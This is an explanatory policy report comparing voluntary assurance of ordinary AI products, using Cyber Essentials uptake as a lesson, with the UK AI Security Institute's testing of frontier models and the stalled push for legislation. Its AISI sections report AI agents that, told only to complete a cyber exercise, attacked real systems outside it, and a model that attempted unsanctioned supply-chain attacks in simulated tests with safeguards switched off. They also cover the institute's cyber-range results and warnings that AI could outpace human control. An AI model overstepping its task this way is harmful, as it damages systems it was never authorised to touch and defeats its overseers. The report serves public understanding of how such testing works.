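Certification bodies issued 46,245 basic Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to June 2026, almost 20% more than in the year before, and about a third of the holders went on to get Cyber Essentials Plus. These numbers come from the security company CyberSmart's analysis of government data in *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026). The government's total of 61,430 counts Plus holders twice.

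CyberSmart compared the number of certificates with the number of UK businesses that have employees. There were 52 certificates per 100 large businesses, 24 per 100 medium-sized ones, 7.4 per 100 small ones and 1.4 per 100 with fewer than ten staff. The overall rate was 3.3 per 100. Because one organisation can hold several certificates, these rates overstate how many businesses have one, especially among large companies. In the DSIT survey, 35% of large businesses and 5% of all businesses said they were certified.

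Only 17% of businesses in the DSIT survey recognised the scheme, even when interviewers mentioned it by name. When the scheme turned ten in 2024, The Record quoted Joseph Jarnecki of the defence think tank RUSI, who saw promising results among certified organisations but thought take-up remained very low.

Contracts account for only part of the demand. In the year to June 2026, about 29% of applicants said that a customer, regulator, insurer, funder or contract required the certificate, including about 11% who needed it for a government contract. The most common reason, at 40%, was to give customers confidence. CyberSmart counts that as a free choice but warns that these firms may be responding to unwritten pressure from customers. Firms renew roughly 85% to 90% of certificates.

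### Whether it works

Ministers often cite the statistic that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. The NCSC attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. The comparison cannot separate the scheme's effect from differences between firms, since those that get certified were probably more careful to begin with. The government also cannot easily check the figure against its own records. In December 2025, Narayan (2025) told MPs that the government knew which organisations had certificates but held no data on whether they had reported a cyber incident in the past year.

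The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* cites a large supply chain that had about 80% fewer security incidents after certification became compulsory. This is a before-and-after comparison of a single case, so other security improvements might explain some of the fall. *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government ministerial speech, reports that an independent evaluation in 2023 found the scheme was protecting organisations of all sizes. Basic controls like those in Cyber Essentials do stop common attacks, so the scheme very likely reduces harm, but probably by less than 92%.

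### What carries over to AI

Only a few percent of employers use Cyber Essentials, even though it is 12 years old, has government backing and is compulsory for some contracts. Uptake is lowest among the smallest firms, the group that AIME was mainly for. These figures suggest that any voluntary AI scheme could also have low uptake. It would probably start with large companies and spread to small suppliers only if those companies demanded it.

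However, a low number of certificates would not prove that few firms were checking their AI, because a firm can take precautions without paying to have them certified. In the DSIT survey, 24% of businesses said they had controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas, nearly five times the share that held the certificate, though some may have overrated their controls.

The method of checking would be harder to copy. The same five controls make sense for a bakery and a law firm, and an auditor can see whether a computer has the latest security update. But what counts as a good AI system depends on what it does, so a bias test that suits the CV software would be little use for a shop's chatbot. General management questions, like AIME's, would suit both firms but reveal little about either product.

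The effects of an AI scheme would also be harder to measure. When a cyber attack succeeds, the certified firm usually suffers and may make an insurance claim, but there is usually no such record when the CV software unfairly rejects someone. The scheme would have to look for such failures itself, for instance by regularly testing a sample of certified firms' products.

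## How does assurance of ordinary AI products differ from the AI Security Institute's testing?

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests AI directly. It runs frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and records what they do. This work fits the government's definition of AI assurance, but an employer would learn very little from a good AISI result about the software that sorts its job applications.

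| | Assurance of an ordinary AI product | AISI's testing of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A product in its setting, such as CV software in one employer's recruitment | A general model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards |
| Main harms | Bias, error, loss of privacy | Cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of human control |
| Examiner | The developer, the user or a hired assurance firm | Government scientists |
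| Access | Whatever the client provides | Whatever the developer provides, sometimes before release and with safeguards off |
| Who pays | Usually the developer or the buyer | Taxpayers |
| Publication | The client decides | AISI publishes reports on some evaluations |
| After a bad result | The client may fix or drop the product, and equality and data protection law still apply | The developer may fix or delay the model, but AISI cannot block it |

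Taxpayers fund AISI, so it fits Groves and colleagues' strict idea of a third party better than a hired assurance firm does. Both still rely on the company they assess to give them access.

Organisations have stronger legal reasons to act on a bad result from ordinary AI assurance than on one from AISI's testing. An employer risks a discrimination claim if it keeps using CV software after an audit shows that the software unfairly rejects women. If AISI finds that a model can carry out a serious cyber attack, the developer has no specific legal duty in Britain to fix the model or hold it back.

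### The CV software and the model beneath it

Suppose the hypothetical CV firm buys its model from a frontier developer, and AISI tested that model before release. The firm then instructs the model to favour applicants with unbroken careers, so women who took time out to raise children drop down the ranking. AISI could not have found this problem because the firm's instructions did not exist when it ran its tests. Bias is also not AISI's focus.

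If the firm removes that instruction and an auditor finds that the software puts forward equally qualified men and women at the same rate, that result gives no evidence about whether the same model could help someone else break into a company's network.

The two checks would overlap more if the firm turned its software into an agent that could read email and open personnel files. The firm would then have to deal with any tendency of the model to go beyond its instructions, and AISI's findings on that tendency would be useful. The firm would still have to test the agent with its own data and permissions.

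In *AI safety*, a briefing for the House of Commons Library, Rough (2026) reports that some researchers object to judging safety from the model alone, because safety also depends on where and how people use a system. She describes, for example, a diagnostic tool that works less well for patients from ethnic minorities. A test of the model's hacking ability would not reveal that harm. The objection is fair, but AISI could not examine every product that firms build on a frontier model, so in Britain that work falls mostly to the voluntary assurance market.

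### How AISI tests a model

Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI in November 2023. Its main job, according to Rough, is to test new types of model before and after release for potentially harmful capabilities. Some tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous when the tester wants it to, while others look at what it does when nobody has asked for anything dangerous. AISI also tests safeguards, such as the filters that developers add to block harmful requests. In the UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan described this as working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use.

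AISI wrote Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations. An evaluation in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model and a rule for scoring the results, so another team can repeat it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, including some in the United States.

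In a series of incidents in 2026, AI agents told only to complete a cyber security exercise attacked real systems outside it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported one such incident in its own testing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute then checked an OpenAI model for the same tendency before release. Other language models simulated the whole setting, so GPT-6 Astra could not reach real systems. The testers also switched off the filters that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt. It attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Because the filters were off and the setting was simulated, the result supports a comparison between the models but does not show how often customers would see such behaviour.

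### The Zero Energy test

AISI's hardest test of cyber capability so far is Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network) on which a model attempts an attack without human help.

Earlier ranges were easier. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company network, and the model starts with access to it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In the institute's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

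AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

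Ten attempts are too few to rank models with much confidence. If two models were equally good, a gap as wide as six successes to three would appear by chance more than a third of the time. Twelve successes in 12 attempts is firmer evidence, and a model with that record very probably succeeds on this range at least three times in four.

AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards off and warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform with them on, as in the public versions. Zero Energy therefore shows what the models can do on a simulated network, but the safeguards would need separate testing to establish how much of that ability reaches the public. The immediate response was advice to possible victims. According to Constantin, the NCSC said that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

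The results also apply to particular versions of a model. AISI noted that a later version of Mythos Preview changed the institute's estimate of what frontier models could do, even though Anthropic had not released a new model. The CV firm has the same problem on a smaller scale, because last year's bias audit may no longer describe the software if the firm's supplier updates the model.

### The law that never came

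AISI's testing is voluntary, like a bias audit. The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and only new legislation could change that.

Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and the King's Speech that July contained a similar commitment. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes a later reply to MPs, written before AISI changed its name in February 2025. In it, ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules. They also planned to give AISI a basis in law, though the stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers.

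The work lapsed before Keir Starmer left office in July 2026, and his government never introduced a bill. By then Narayan was noncommittal. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that he told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but pointed out that AISI already received recent frontier models before release. The nearest thing to a new law is a power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used it by mid-October, according to Rough.

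Supporters of AI legislation disagree about what AISI should become. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute favoured a narrow bill on frontier safety but argued that making AISI a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. Developers may well be less open with scientists who can punish them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was more concerned about relying on voluntary cooperation, which it warned does not guarantee access before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. In November 2026 it listed ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of any power to restrict or halt deployment.

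These positions are compatible if Parliament gives the powers to another body and leaves the science to AISI. But the committee acknowledged that most of the companies that build the leading models are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then delay its launch there.

### Seventeen days without assured access

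The weakness of the voluntary arrangement became obvious on 24 September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' account, carried by the Deccan Chronicle as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

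American pressure may not have been the only difficulty. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) called this a softer stance by the Trump administration on international AI safety efforts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but they counted from one newspaper report to the other, so the actual gap may have been somewhat longer or shorter. The British government confirmed on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

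AISI quickly regained access, but Britain had no legal power to require it. If a client withdraws a bias auditor's access, the auditor can at least advise the employer not to buy the product. AISI has no comparable customer to advise, and British businesses could have started using the new models without waiting for AISI to test them.

### What the government proposed instead

The confirmation was part of a wider package, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Under the package, the government would use frontier AI to strengthen its own cyber defences, after two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. It would also work with the NCSC and AISI on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to deal with AI that escapes human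 oversight, and look at how organisations might report serious incidents and near misses.

Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. AISI could not enforce this, so it was a request. Four days earlier, Breese (2026) had reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

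AISI's warnings became sharper on 29 November, when its directors wrote about developers' growing use of AI to build their next models in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the main points. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This forecast by informed officials deserves attention, but it is a different kind of evidence from 12 recorded runs on a cyber range.

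Burnham published the letter the next day. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wanted the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Under its four guardrails, humans could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts could check how developers managed those risks, and the public could be confident that AI was a force for good. AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The Budget had set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement did not give AISI's share.

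The guardrails answer some of the MPs' concerns in principle, especially on independent checks and incident reporting. But Burnham only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, so participation is still voluntary. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill imposes duties, including a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks, but they fall on essential services, data centres and managed IT providers rather than on model developers as such. Khan (2026) wrote in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* on 1 December that "Principles are not laws". The government had still not committed to new AI legislation at that point.

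### Where the two kinds of testing meet

Product auditors and AISI's scientists share some problems, and the government has begun to fund work on them. In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new assurance technology. That is about 1% of the assurance industry's estimated yearly contribution to the economy, according to DSIT's figures, so the fund could pay for some useful tools but is unlikely to change the market on its own.

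Measurement is another shared problem. It is hard to learn much from ten attempts on a cyber range, and small bias audits have the same difficulty. Suppose an auditor runs applications from 100 men and 100 women through the CV software, and it puts forward 30 men and 18 women. A gap that wide would appear about one time in 20 even if the software treated both groups alike. With 1,000 of each, the same percentage gap would almost never appear by chance. Agreed methods for choosing sample sizes and reporting uncertainty would help in both kinds of test. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, opened a Centre for AI Measurement in November 2026.

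The government expects some of the same expertise to be useful for AI verification, the checking of whether claims about how a system was developed, tested and assessed are true. In October it promised to give details of its support for this work in the coming months.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to go much further and "anchor" the domestic assurance market. Under their proposal, Inspect would become the industry's standard software, so new firms wouldn't have to pay to build their own. AISI would also help set assurance requirements for government purchasing, especially for critical national infrastructure, where they think some uses will need domestic assessors. UKAS could then certify firms that met the requirements, which would give public buyers a list of suppliers and give the firms a mark of quality to show private clients.

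The roadmap doesn't require anyone to hire an assessor, so demand from government contracts would help. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri's article overstates the economic case. It attributes 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year to an ecosystem that grew up around AISI and the 2023 AI safety summit, but DSIT's figures cover the whole assurance market, including AI developers and diversified firms. The article also says the roadmap estimates that the market could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, but DSIT's projection was £18.8 billion for 2035.

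The most serious objection is staffing, which the article itself raises. AISI pays less than the private sector, and the article warns against overstretching its technical staff, who are its most important asset. It suggests that moving away from testing models before release would free some capacity. Twelve days after the article appeared, AISI's directors told the Prime Minister that AI might outrun human control, which makes this an awkward time to move testers to other work. The new Budget money might pay for extra staff instead, if AISI can recruit them.

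The proposal would also take AISI beyond its remit as a security research body, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept, so ministers would have to widen that remit. They could start with AI agents in power stations or hospitals, where AISI's knowledge of cyber attacks and loss of control is relevant. The case for involving AISI in recruitment software is much weaker, because an auditor there needs to know equality law and how recruiters use a shortlist, and AISI has no particular expertise in either.
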